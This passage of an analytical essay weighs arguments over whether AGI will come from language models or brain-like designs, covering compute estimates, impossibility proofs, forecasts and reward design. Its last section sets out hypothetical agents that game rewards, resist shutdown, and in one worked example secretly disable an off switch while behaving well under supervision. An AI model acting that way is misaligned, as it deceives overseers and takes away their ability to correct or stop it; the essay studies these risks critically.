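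NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes one reply to LeCun, that the 17-year-old learning to drive had also had 17 years of training. This is fair, since learner drivers already know how objects move and what pedestrians are likely to do. A language model's training could likewise prepare it to learn a new task from a few examples, as Astra did. But a teenager encounters far less text in 17 years than a language model is trained on, so the reply explains only part of the gap in how efficiently the two learn.

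### The physical world

LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the world. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* (2026) gives his calculation. A large language model trains on up to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of about three bytes each. That is roughly 90 terabytes of text, which a person would need several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so the child has received about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone.

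The calculation shows that vision supplies a lot of data, but not that a system needs this data to become intelligent. Much of it is repetitive, because a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. Children who are born blind grow up to reason and plan. More video doesn't seem to be enough either, since V-JEPA 2 trained on far more hours of it than the child has been awake and still needed people to break its tasks into steps.

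Of the five alleged gaps, the one in robotics has probably held up best. LeCun wrote in November that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. This is useful work, but it is only one factory task. JEPA, LeCun's alternative, may not be what fills the gap, since Gemini Robotics grew out of a large language model that also processes images.

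### What researchers believe

In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that most researchers were sceptical, not just a few famous critics. But the respondents answered before nearly all the results of 2026. The question was also ambiguous, since they could count reinforcement learning or external memory either as part of current approaches or as something new. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is more recent, but it is about when AGI will arrive, not which method will produce it.

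Some people think AGI is already here. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compares the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. On this view, later improvements make the models better but not more general. More recently, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang have claimed that AGI has arrived, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that Astra is "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3.

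The Foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When it launched the benchmark, the Foundation had warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of such work. In a 2018 book quoted by TechRadar, Judea Pearl objected that deep learning finds statistical patterns but does not understand cause and effect. His objection is less convincing now that models can experiment in an unfamiliar game and predict what their actions will do.

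Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that language models are general in the sense that they aren't limited to a fixed list of tasks. But if AGI means a machine that can learn and do the range of work that people can, the models' failures on ordinary office tasks and their lack of lasting learning are good reasons to say that AGI did not exist at the end of 2026.

### Three different claims about the alternatives

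People often confuse whether other approaches are still worth pursuing with whether language models will stall. Predictions that they will stall have a poor record: progress did not hit the wall Marcus predicted in 2022, and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark stayed difficult for only about six months. Critics can fairly say that these gains came not just from scaling but also from reinforcement learning, memory systems and the ability to run code. But developers could add all of these without abandoning the language model, so critics may be right about scaling and still wrong about how far language models will get.

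Another method could be worth having even if language models keep improving, because it might be cheaper or safer. The Foundation spent between $17,000 and $50,000 on each of Astra's test runs, whereas its human players cost about $13 per game attempted, and their brains used a fraction of a cent's worth of energy. Much cheaper general intelligence is therefore physically possible, but whether any existing brain-inspired design could provide it is unproven, since none has a comparable range of abilities. Advocates of the alternatives disagree about safety. LeCun promises controllable systems, but Byrnes thinks that language models obey common-sense instructions partly because they imitate people, and that a brain-like AGI would lack this advantage.

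Language models may also find the next method themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted some of the supporting findings, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. The rejected papers and useless test designs suggest that models are still much better at carrying out research than at choosing it. A neuroscientist with an idea about the cortex could use them to write the program, run the ablations and scale up whatever works, which would help AMI Labs and Astera as well as the companies that build language models.

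## Is human-level AI within reach, and what do the arguments against it show?

Even if language models speed up AI research, human-level AI could still be out of reach. Some critics think the brain is too complicated to understand in any reasonable time, and others claim to have proved that the project must fail. Computing power is another open question, and one of the best-known methods of forecasting when AGI will arrive is based on it.

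### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's forecasts in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

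Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so progress slows. Allen and Greaves thought the brain was an extreme case because evolution had refined each of its circuits for a particular job, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, sees the same pattern in cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world had also seemed hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it.

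Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to describe so many separate designs. He had made the same calculation earlier, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. Removing repeated sequences from the genome leaves about 23 million bytes, far too few to list the brain's connections one by one. He concluded that genes must specify processes that begin with random connections and then organise themselves.

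This is a good answer to the claim that evolution refined every circuit individually, but a weaker one to the complexity brake, because a short recipe can still be very hard to find. The biologist PZ Myers also objected in 2010 that the genome does not describe a brain by itself. Cells build the brain through interactions among proteins and with their surroundings, and a programmer would have to reproduce the effects of those interactions or show that they do not matter.

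Progress in AI has done more to weaken Allen and Greaves's argument. They thought researchers were far from creating an equivalent of the brain from scratch and unlikely to speed up. A year later a deep network won the ImageNet competition, and engineers went on to build language models without understanding the brain, or even the finished models, in detail. AI Impacts had already pointed out that the article offered too little evidence about rates of progress to support a date. The argument holds up better for neuroscience, because researchers have had the roundworm's wiring diagram for forty years and have not produced a faithful emulation. It gives us reason to expect that a complete account of the brain will take a long time, though building AGI may not require one.

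### How much of the brain would engineers need to understand?

Allen and Greaves wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. Byrnes also discusses birds in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post of his series, but he draws a more hopeful lesson. The Wright brothers learned a great deal from soaring birds, left out the flapping, and used propellers like those on airships. They wanted to fly, which took much less knowledge than simulating a bird would have.

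Byrnes gives three reasons to expect the same of brain-like AGI. The first is that engineers can leave out parts of the brain. Some people born without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs, as do some adults who are missing a hemisphere. These cases show that intelligence can survive the loss of a large structure. But the rest of a growing brain may take over some of the missing part's work, so an AGI might still need to do that work. Each person also lacks only one or two structures, so these cases don't show that engineers could omit all of them at once.

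He also thinks engineers can ignore most of the detail inside neurons. He expects the brain's algorithms could run on ordinary silicon, just as a program written in C can run on chips with different basic instructions. This view assumes that the biological details matter only because they carry out an algorithm that engineers can separate from them. The assumption is plausible because computers already reproduce some learning rules found in animals, but nobody has isolated the cortex's full algorithm.

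The third reason is that learning creates most of the complexity. Programmers would write a fairly short learning algorithm, which would then set perhaps trillions of adjustable values through experience. This argument depends on Byrnes's disputed claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Even a short algorithm can also take decades to find. Frank Rosenblatt described his perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958, but backpropagation did not become a popular way to train networks with several layers until 1986.

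For these reasons, the task is much smaller than explaining the whole brain, but it may still be too large to finish soon.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can create AGI in practice by training a machine on human behaviour. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't claim that AGI is impossible in principle.

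They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of every machine learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her data consist of situations paired with things people do in them. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that behaves somewhat like a person. For a situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of behaviours a person might show and *B* the set of all possible behaviours. Her program *A* succeeds if

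probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. *n* is the length of the description of the situation, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as *n* grows, though no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*. If 50 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so with a margin of 0.01, the program needs to succeed only 6 per cent of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that even this modest task is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs become unattainable as situations become more complex.

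The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable under standard assumptions. It involves a source of examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The proof works roughly as follows:

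1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets her target.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour. Guessing is now right half the time.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. If it does noticeably better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it fails in many repeated attempts, there is almost certainly no such program.
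4. The method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is intractable, the method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step. Dr. Ingenia needed a method that learns from human behaviour, but the proof assumes one that learns from any source a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour has much structure. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves. A method could exploit such structure to learn from human behaviour and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance.

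Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet. The same proof would then show that no one can train a network to classify those images, although researchers did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

The idealised conditions do not support the conclusion that real engineers face a task at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's. Van Rooij and colleagues draw this conclusion because real engineers have worse data, but their proof also makes her task harder by requiring her method to work on arbitrary data.

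To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular source of data is hard to learn from. They might look for a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn, such as carrying out encryption algorithms. Guerzhoy points out that people usually do such calculations with pen and paper, and that the task might be much easier for a learner given the intermediate steps. A proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others. Convolutional networks learn images well because their design suits images, and a suitable design for human behaviour might also exist, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved this.

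Language models are another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to human behaviour. If a model chooses among 100,000 word fragments, a random guess matches the next one in a document once in 100,000 tries, and real models do far better. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that text is only part of human behaviour and that performance will stop improving as situations become more complex. That prediction may be true, but it needs evidence that the theorem does not supply.

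In a further article in 2026, van Rooij and Guest again relied on the 2024 proof. According to Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, they also compared AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. The comparison is a good argument against treating a language model as a theory of the mind. But an AGI could work without explaining human thought, just as sailors could use the tables without a theory of tides.

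### Is the mind too irregular to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the stronger claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence because people and their surroundings form a complex system that keeps changing.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument centres on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average for one individual over a long time equals the average across many individuals at one moment. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all possible players grows by 5 per cent per round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together leave a player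 with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much money. If everyone starts with $100, a few very lucky players raise the average after 100 rounds to about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith think human life is non-ergodic in a much more complicated way. A machine learns from a sample of past situations, and if new situations come from a different distribution, good results in training don't guarantee good results in them. This is a problem for machine learning, but people also have to learn from the past and act in a changing world. Their judgments are fallible as a result, but they are still intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith would say that people can adapt spontaneously because they are complex systems themselves. Landgrebe and Smith would then need to show that no program can adapt well enough. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is some evidence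 that a program can, although the games are much simpler than life.

They also reject the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. The simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and a model of their surroundings, which nobody can obtain. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a human brain also follows only one course, so a simulation that did the same would have human-level intelligence. Their practical objection to copying a brain particle by particle is sound, but AGI developers do not need to do that.

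Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmark scores are weak evidence of general ability. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which leading models had scored near 80 per cent. Several models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which suggests that their scores were too high. The audit also found faulty tests that rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith contrast these scores with about 23 per cent on the newer SWE-bench Pro, though they acknowledge that its tasks are harder. That figure dates from the benchmark's release, and later models have scored higher. They are right to distrust many benchmarks, but a model could not produce a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis by recalling memorised answers.

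### Bodies and societies

Landgrebe and Smith describe intelligence as a product of a whole organism living among other people. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that human understanding depends on having a body and on practical skills that programmers cannot reduce to rules.

There is good evidence that action helps animals learn. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One walked around while a harness carried the other through the same movements, so both saw much the same things. The active kittens learned to judge depth and guide their paws by sight, but the passive ones did not until they could move around freely. This suggests a system may learn less by watching than by seeing the results of its own movements.

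Byrnes accepts part of this argument. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he expects an AGI to need some way of acting, but says this could be as simple as calling up a particular page of a book. He gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish poet who was quadriplegic all his life. If intelligence does need a body, Byrnes says, engineers can give an AGI a robotic or virtual one, and they can program virtual hormones too.

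Nolan's case is strong evidence that a person does not need control of their limbs to become intelligent. It is weaker evidence that a person needs no body, because he could see and hear, and typed with a pointer attached to his head. Building a substitute for a body may also be harder than Byrnes suggests. Simulated worlds leave out much of what happens when objects bend or break, or liquids spill, and a physical robot can practise only in real time. A need for embodiment could therefore make AGI slower and more expensive to develop, but it isn't a reason to think that AGI requires a biological body.

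Another objection is that people get things done through cooperation and trial and error, and no single mind invented science. Byrnes agrees that society matters, but replies that billions of people developed language, science and a $100 trillion economy without outside help, which billions of rocks could not have done. If brain-like AGIs had the same abilities as people, groups of them could cooperate too. This seems right, although it assumes that engineers can reproduce the social abilities people use to teach, trust and correct one another. The AGIs would also start with access to what people have already written down. They would still need to run experiments to learn anything that nobody had recorded, and thinking faster would not shorten a clinical trial.

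### How much computing power does a brain need?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith makes one estimate by counting the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce each signal's effect. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. After considering other methods as well, Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the probability of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 per cent.

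A billion seconds is about 32 years, so the brain of a 32-year-old would have used

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, which are 20 and 500 times the figure for a human life. If these estimates are right, developers already have enough computing power for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but they lack the algorithm.

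Byrnes draws this conclusion, and thinks even small companies can afford a lifetime's worth of computation, or will within a decade. A leading data-centre chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Renting one for a billion seconds at $2 an hour would cost about $560,000, and a thousand chips could finish in 12 days if the work divided neatly among them. Such low costs would make this research hard to regulate by watching for large data centres. Electricity need not be a serious obstacle either. A machine that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw about 20 kilowatts, which costs $3 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

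However, the conclusion depends heavily on Carlsmith's estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second for spiking neurons would raise the lifetime total to 10²⁷ operations, twice what Grok 4 used. At 10²¹ operations per second, the total would be 10³⁰, or 2,000 times what Grok 4 used. The calculation also leaves out memory and the movement of data between chips, which could be bottlenecks.

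The other assumption is that developers do not have to repeat evolution's work. A baby starts with a learning algorithm, a brain layout and inborn rewards, all of which evolution found by testing enormous numbers of animals. If researchers can find equivalents through insight and a few experiments, 10²⁴ is a useful guide. If they have to find them by training many generations of artificial creatures, they could need far more computation than anyone can afford. The small size of the genome limits how much evolution had to store but not how many designs it had to try, so it does not settle which of these is the case.

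### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used similar estimates to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses several biological quantities to estimate how much computation training might take. They range from the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs in a human lifetime to a rough estimate of about 10⁴¹ for all the brains in the history of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to values in between, which she calculated by assuming a neural network about as powerful as the brain and extrapolating from existing networks to estimate how much training it would need.

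She then estimated when a developer could afford that much, taking into account cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets. If the best training run falls short by a factor *G*, and affordable computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a factor *g* each year, then

years to wait = log *G* / log *g*

A millionfold gap would take about 20 years to close if *g* = 2, but 10 if *g* = 4. Cotra's median date was about 2050, but in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

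Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that knowing how much computation the brain uses helps very little in estimating how much a machine with different algorithms would need, just as knowing how many calories a pigeon eats would not have helped anyone in 1880 predict the first aeroplane. He also pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by about 2010. He added that people tend to put AGI about 30 years in the future whenever they are asked, and Cotra's median was 30 years away.

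Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the method was most useful for setting rough limits. If evolution produced human intelligence with 10⁴¹ operations and no foresight, engineers should not need more. That is reasonable if the estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environments. But a limit that high does very little to narrow down the dates, since it is about 200 trillion times as much computation as Grok 4 used. GPT-4 passed the low estimate, which is based on a human lifetime, without becoming an AGI, so that much computation is not enough with current algorithms. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems right about the dates, even if the estimates help to show that computing power is not an obvious barrier.

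### Forecasts and their record

Confident forecasts of human-level AI have often failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In a 2006 talk, Goertzel proposed that people could reach a "positive singularity" in ten years if they really tried. He can say that nobody gave the project the money it needed, but that defense makes the forecast hard to test.

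The dates in other early forecasts have not yet passed. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, according to Markoff (2016). Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, expected machines to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century. In 2011, Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", gave even odds for 2028. These dates look much less far-fetched than they did ten years ago. But even if one of them proves right, it will only weakly support the forecaster's theory of intelligence. Kurzweil, for example, expected a different kind of pattern recogniser from the neural networks that have brought AI closer to his goal.

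Forecasts made in 2026 vary widely, partly because they concern different events. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has one question about a "weakly general" AI that passes a set of tests, and another about a more general system that can also assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting events) about systems that outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

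| Forecaster | Event | Median or range |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Byrnes | Superintelligent brain-like AGI | 5 to 25 years |

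The institute's experts gave a median probability of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, so the 2050 date doesn't account for the possibility that AGI comes much later or never. They answered in April and May, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and might give earlier dates now. Byrnes qualifies his own forecast, saying AGI could also take less than 5 years or more than 25. Overmann, who believes he has found the brain's core algorithm, gives no date but calls a minimal AGI a realistic research goal that would cost less than scaling up deep networks. He hasn't yet shown that his algorithm can do anything close to that.

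Forecasts about language models can draw on measured trends, but brain-like AGI has no comparable trend because its arrival depends on when someone finds the missing algorithm. Byrnes's wide range reflects this uncertainty. Narrowing it would require evidence of partial success, such as a brain-inspired system that keeps learning new kinds of tasks as it grows.

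## Would an AGI modelled on the brain have dangerous goals?

If researchers find the brain's learning algorithm, they will also have to choose goals for a machine that runs it. Hawkins, LeCun and Goertzel all hope to build human-level AI, and none of them expects it to turn against people by default. Byrnes agrees with Hawkins and LeCun on much of how such a machine would work, but he expects it to be ruthless unless someone first solves an open problem.

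### Why some researchers expect little danger

Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains*, separates the neocortex, which models the world, from the older parts of the brain, which supply basic drives. South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* calls the struggle between them an underlying theme of the book. Hawkins wants engineers to copy the model-building and, according to a summary by Shortform, discard aspects of the old brain. He compares a model of the world to a map. A general can use a map to surround an enemy and a trader can use it to find customers, but neither goal is in the map. A machine with a neocortex and no old brain would therefore have no urge to survive or dominate unless someone added one. Hawkins accepts that a machine that acts will need some goals, but he expects its designers to choose safe ones.

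LeCun expects intelligent machines to have drives, and wants engineers to build in the right ones. He calls this "objective-driven AI", and *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) presents it as a route to machines that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". The machine would search for actions that achieve the objectives people give it and reject any whose predicted results violate a guardrail. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that he considers submission to humans and empathy the two essential guardrails. He would add many simpler ones. The Decoder gives his example of a robot that must not swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife.

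LeCun was responding to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who fears that AI will eventually threaten humanity. According to Fortune (2025), Hinton wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it protects people as a mother protects a baby. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal.

He thinks his approach is safer than language models. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that systems should be safe by design and not by fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to improve a language model's behaviour. He also said in an April 2026 lecture, reported by Brown University (2026), that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. This is a good argument for world models, since a robot that foresees a spill can avoid it. But foresight also helps a manipulative agent, so prediction makes a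 system safer only if the system tries to avoid the harmful consequences it predicts.

Goertzel's view is less tied to a particular design. In 2010 he wrote an essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carries on its website, about what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, a group that included Yudkowsky. The idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel complained that he could not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he assembled one from four premises:

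- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
- An AGI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly.
- If it does so without a provably safe design, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible but doubted the others. He argued that human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, which suggests that they are robust. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe, because nobody knows how to express "safety" as a precise mathematical goal, and because a system with limited computing power would probably have to be somewhat unpredictable. He preferred to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers,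 and study their ethics by experiment. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse such systems.

Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and he said he had no strong sense of how likely a good outcome was. His essay successfully argues that disaster is not nearly certain, but it gives much less reason to think that the risk is small.

### Byrnes's argument

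Byrnes's case does not depend on random minds or on the need for a proof. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, and his earlier *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* reason roughly as follows:

1. *A capable agent needs a reward function.* Until rewards have taught it which results are good, it has no reason to prefer one plan to another.
2. *Programmers choose the reward function.* The source code will have an empty slot for it. The AGI's desires will depend on the code they put there, whatever they meant it to do.
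3. *Understanding people does not make an agent care about them.* Suppose you see a man named Ahmed queue for ice cream. You learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives you a reason to queue only if you already like ice cream. Most people would also feel something for Ahmed if he looked sad. Byrnes attributes this to inborn social rewards from the steering subsystem. Without them, an agent could understand Ahmed perfectly and still treat him as an obstacle, just as a hunter can understand a deer.
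4. *Nobody knows how to write those rewards.* Programmers would have to reward something easier to measure, such as smiles or approval. A powerful learner will look for any way to increase the measurement, including ways they never intended. Byrnes mentions a game-playing program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.
5. *Different long-term goals call for the same means.* Almost anything an agent wants in the distant future is easier to get if it has resources, stays switched on and prevents others from changing its goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that resists being switched off, without any fear of death, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".
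6. *Trial and error eventually stops working.* Today, researchers who see an agent misbehave can turn it off, change the reward and try again. An agent that plans well enough would anticipate this and might behave well until nobody could stop it.

Experience with reinforcement learning strongly supports the claim that agents exploit poorly designed rewards. The claim that kindness needs its own inborn rewards is more speculative, but the rodent cells that control parenting give it some support. The last step has the least direct evidence, because it concerns agents more capable than any that exist. It is also the main disagreement with Goertzel, whose plan depends on early systems revealing their faults while people can still correct them. An artificial toddler would probably reveal its faults, but a more capable successor might have learned which ones to hide.

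Byrnes does not think disaster is inevitable. In his view, instrumental convergence follows from strong preferences about the distant future, and an agent may have other preferences too. He is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky, who often compares AI training to evolution. Evolution could influence human desires only indirectly, by selecting inborn drives that shaped each person's desires during life. Byrnes expects AGI programmers to write the drives directly, which would remove one of the two stages at which something can go wrong.

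### A plausible reward that goes wrong

LeCun's 2022 plan for autonomous machine intelligence includes an intrinsic cost module, which acts as a reward function. It outputs a single number for the agent's "discomfort", which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. Engineers would make the module unchangeable, so the agent could not alter its basic drives through learning. A second component, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. LeCun suggests that a robot could feel good when it interacts with people, sees their joy or receives praise, and bad when it sees them in pain.

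Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, tries to turn this brief description into a design. People watch videos from the robot's camera and rate five things from 0 to 10, and a neural network learns to predict their ratings. Suppose the engineers then define

reward = interaction + joy + company + praise − pain

A robot that makes ordinary visits to people might get 6 + 5 + 8 + 2 − 1 = 20 points a day. Byrnes imagines that it could instead strap people to beds and give them a constant supply of heroin, so that they deliriously thank it for continuing. The network might give this 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 0 = 40 points.

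Engineers would presumably switch the robot off as soon as they found out. But if it can plan ahead, the threat of being switched off changes the best plan without making the drugs less attractive. With numbers made up for illustration, its options over 100 days are:

| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Pay ordinary visits throughout | 100 × 20 = 2,000 |
| Drug people at once and be switched off after a day | 1 × 40 = 40 |
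| Visit for 50 days while secretly disabling the off switch, then drug people for 50 days | 50 × 20 + 50 × 40 = 3,000 |

For the first 50 days, an observer could not tell the third plan from the first by watching the visits. Byrnes therefore thinks good behaviour under supervision would be poor evidence of good motives in such an agent. Similarly, if the engineers subtract points whenever they catch the robot doing harm, it can learn either to avoid harm or to avoid getting caught, and both earn the same reward in training.

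Byrnes adds that the robot would not necessarily choose the drugs. It makes decisions using the critic's predictions, and the critic may not predict a high reward for a situation the robot has never experienced. He compares this to his own lack of interest in trying heroin. But an inventive agent also considers plans unlike anything in its experience, and it may pick one because the critic overestimates the reward. The agent can usually learn from such a mistake, but not if the plan was to copy itself to other computers or rewrite its own reward function.

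The rating network has its own weakness. The robot might discover that films of happy people also raise the score, start making them, and then find that certain strange textures raise it even more. Engineers could train the network to rate these films low, but they would have to do the same for every other trick the robot could find.

LeCun's other suggested drives could also cause conflict. A robot that feels hunger when its battery runs low has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. A curious robot has a reason to escape from people who give it nothing new to explore. Engineers could leave out hunger, but Byrnes thinks an AGI may need curiosity to learn at all.

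One reader objected that LeCun's module would receive the world model's abstract features instead of raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the rating network harder to fool but said it would also make the examples harder to label. If a person feels well physically but is distressed, the right label depends on which of these facts the features represent. The features would also change as the world model learned, while the cost module has to stay fixed.

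*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's architecture. In the discussion below Byrnes's post, the same writer suggested using other networks to translate the world model's states into readable text. The higher levels of the world model would have to change very slowly, perhaps hardly at all over five years, so that people could keep up. This might help, but it would give up much of the continual learning that is supposed to distinguish such a system from a language model.

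A fairer defence of LeCun is that he published a broad vision, every part of which still needs work. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares AI safety to the safety of aircraft, and engineers made flying very safe through careful design and regulation. Byrnes instead compares building such an AI to engineering a new intelligent species. If someone proposed that with only a few sentences on how to make the species care about people, he would want that problem solved before any other work continued. Which comparison fits depends on whether the system can work against its designers. Simple robots, like aircraft, cannot deceive inspectors, so the methods of aviation safety should work for them, but those methods may not work for an agent that can deceive.

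### Hawkins's machine and Sutton and Silver's agents

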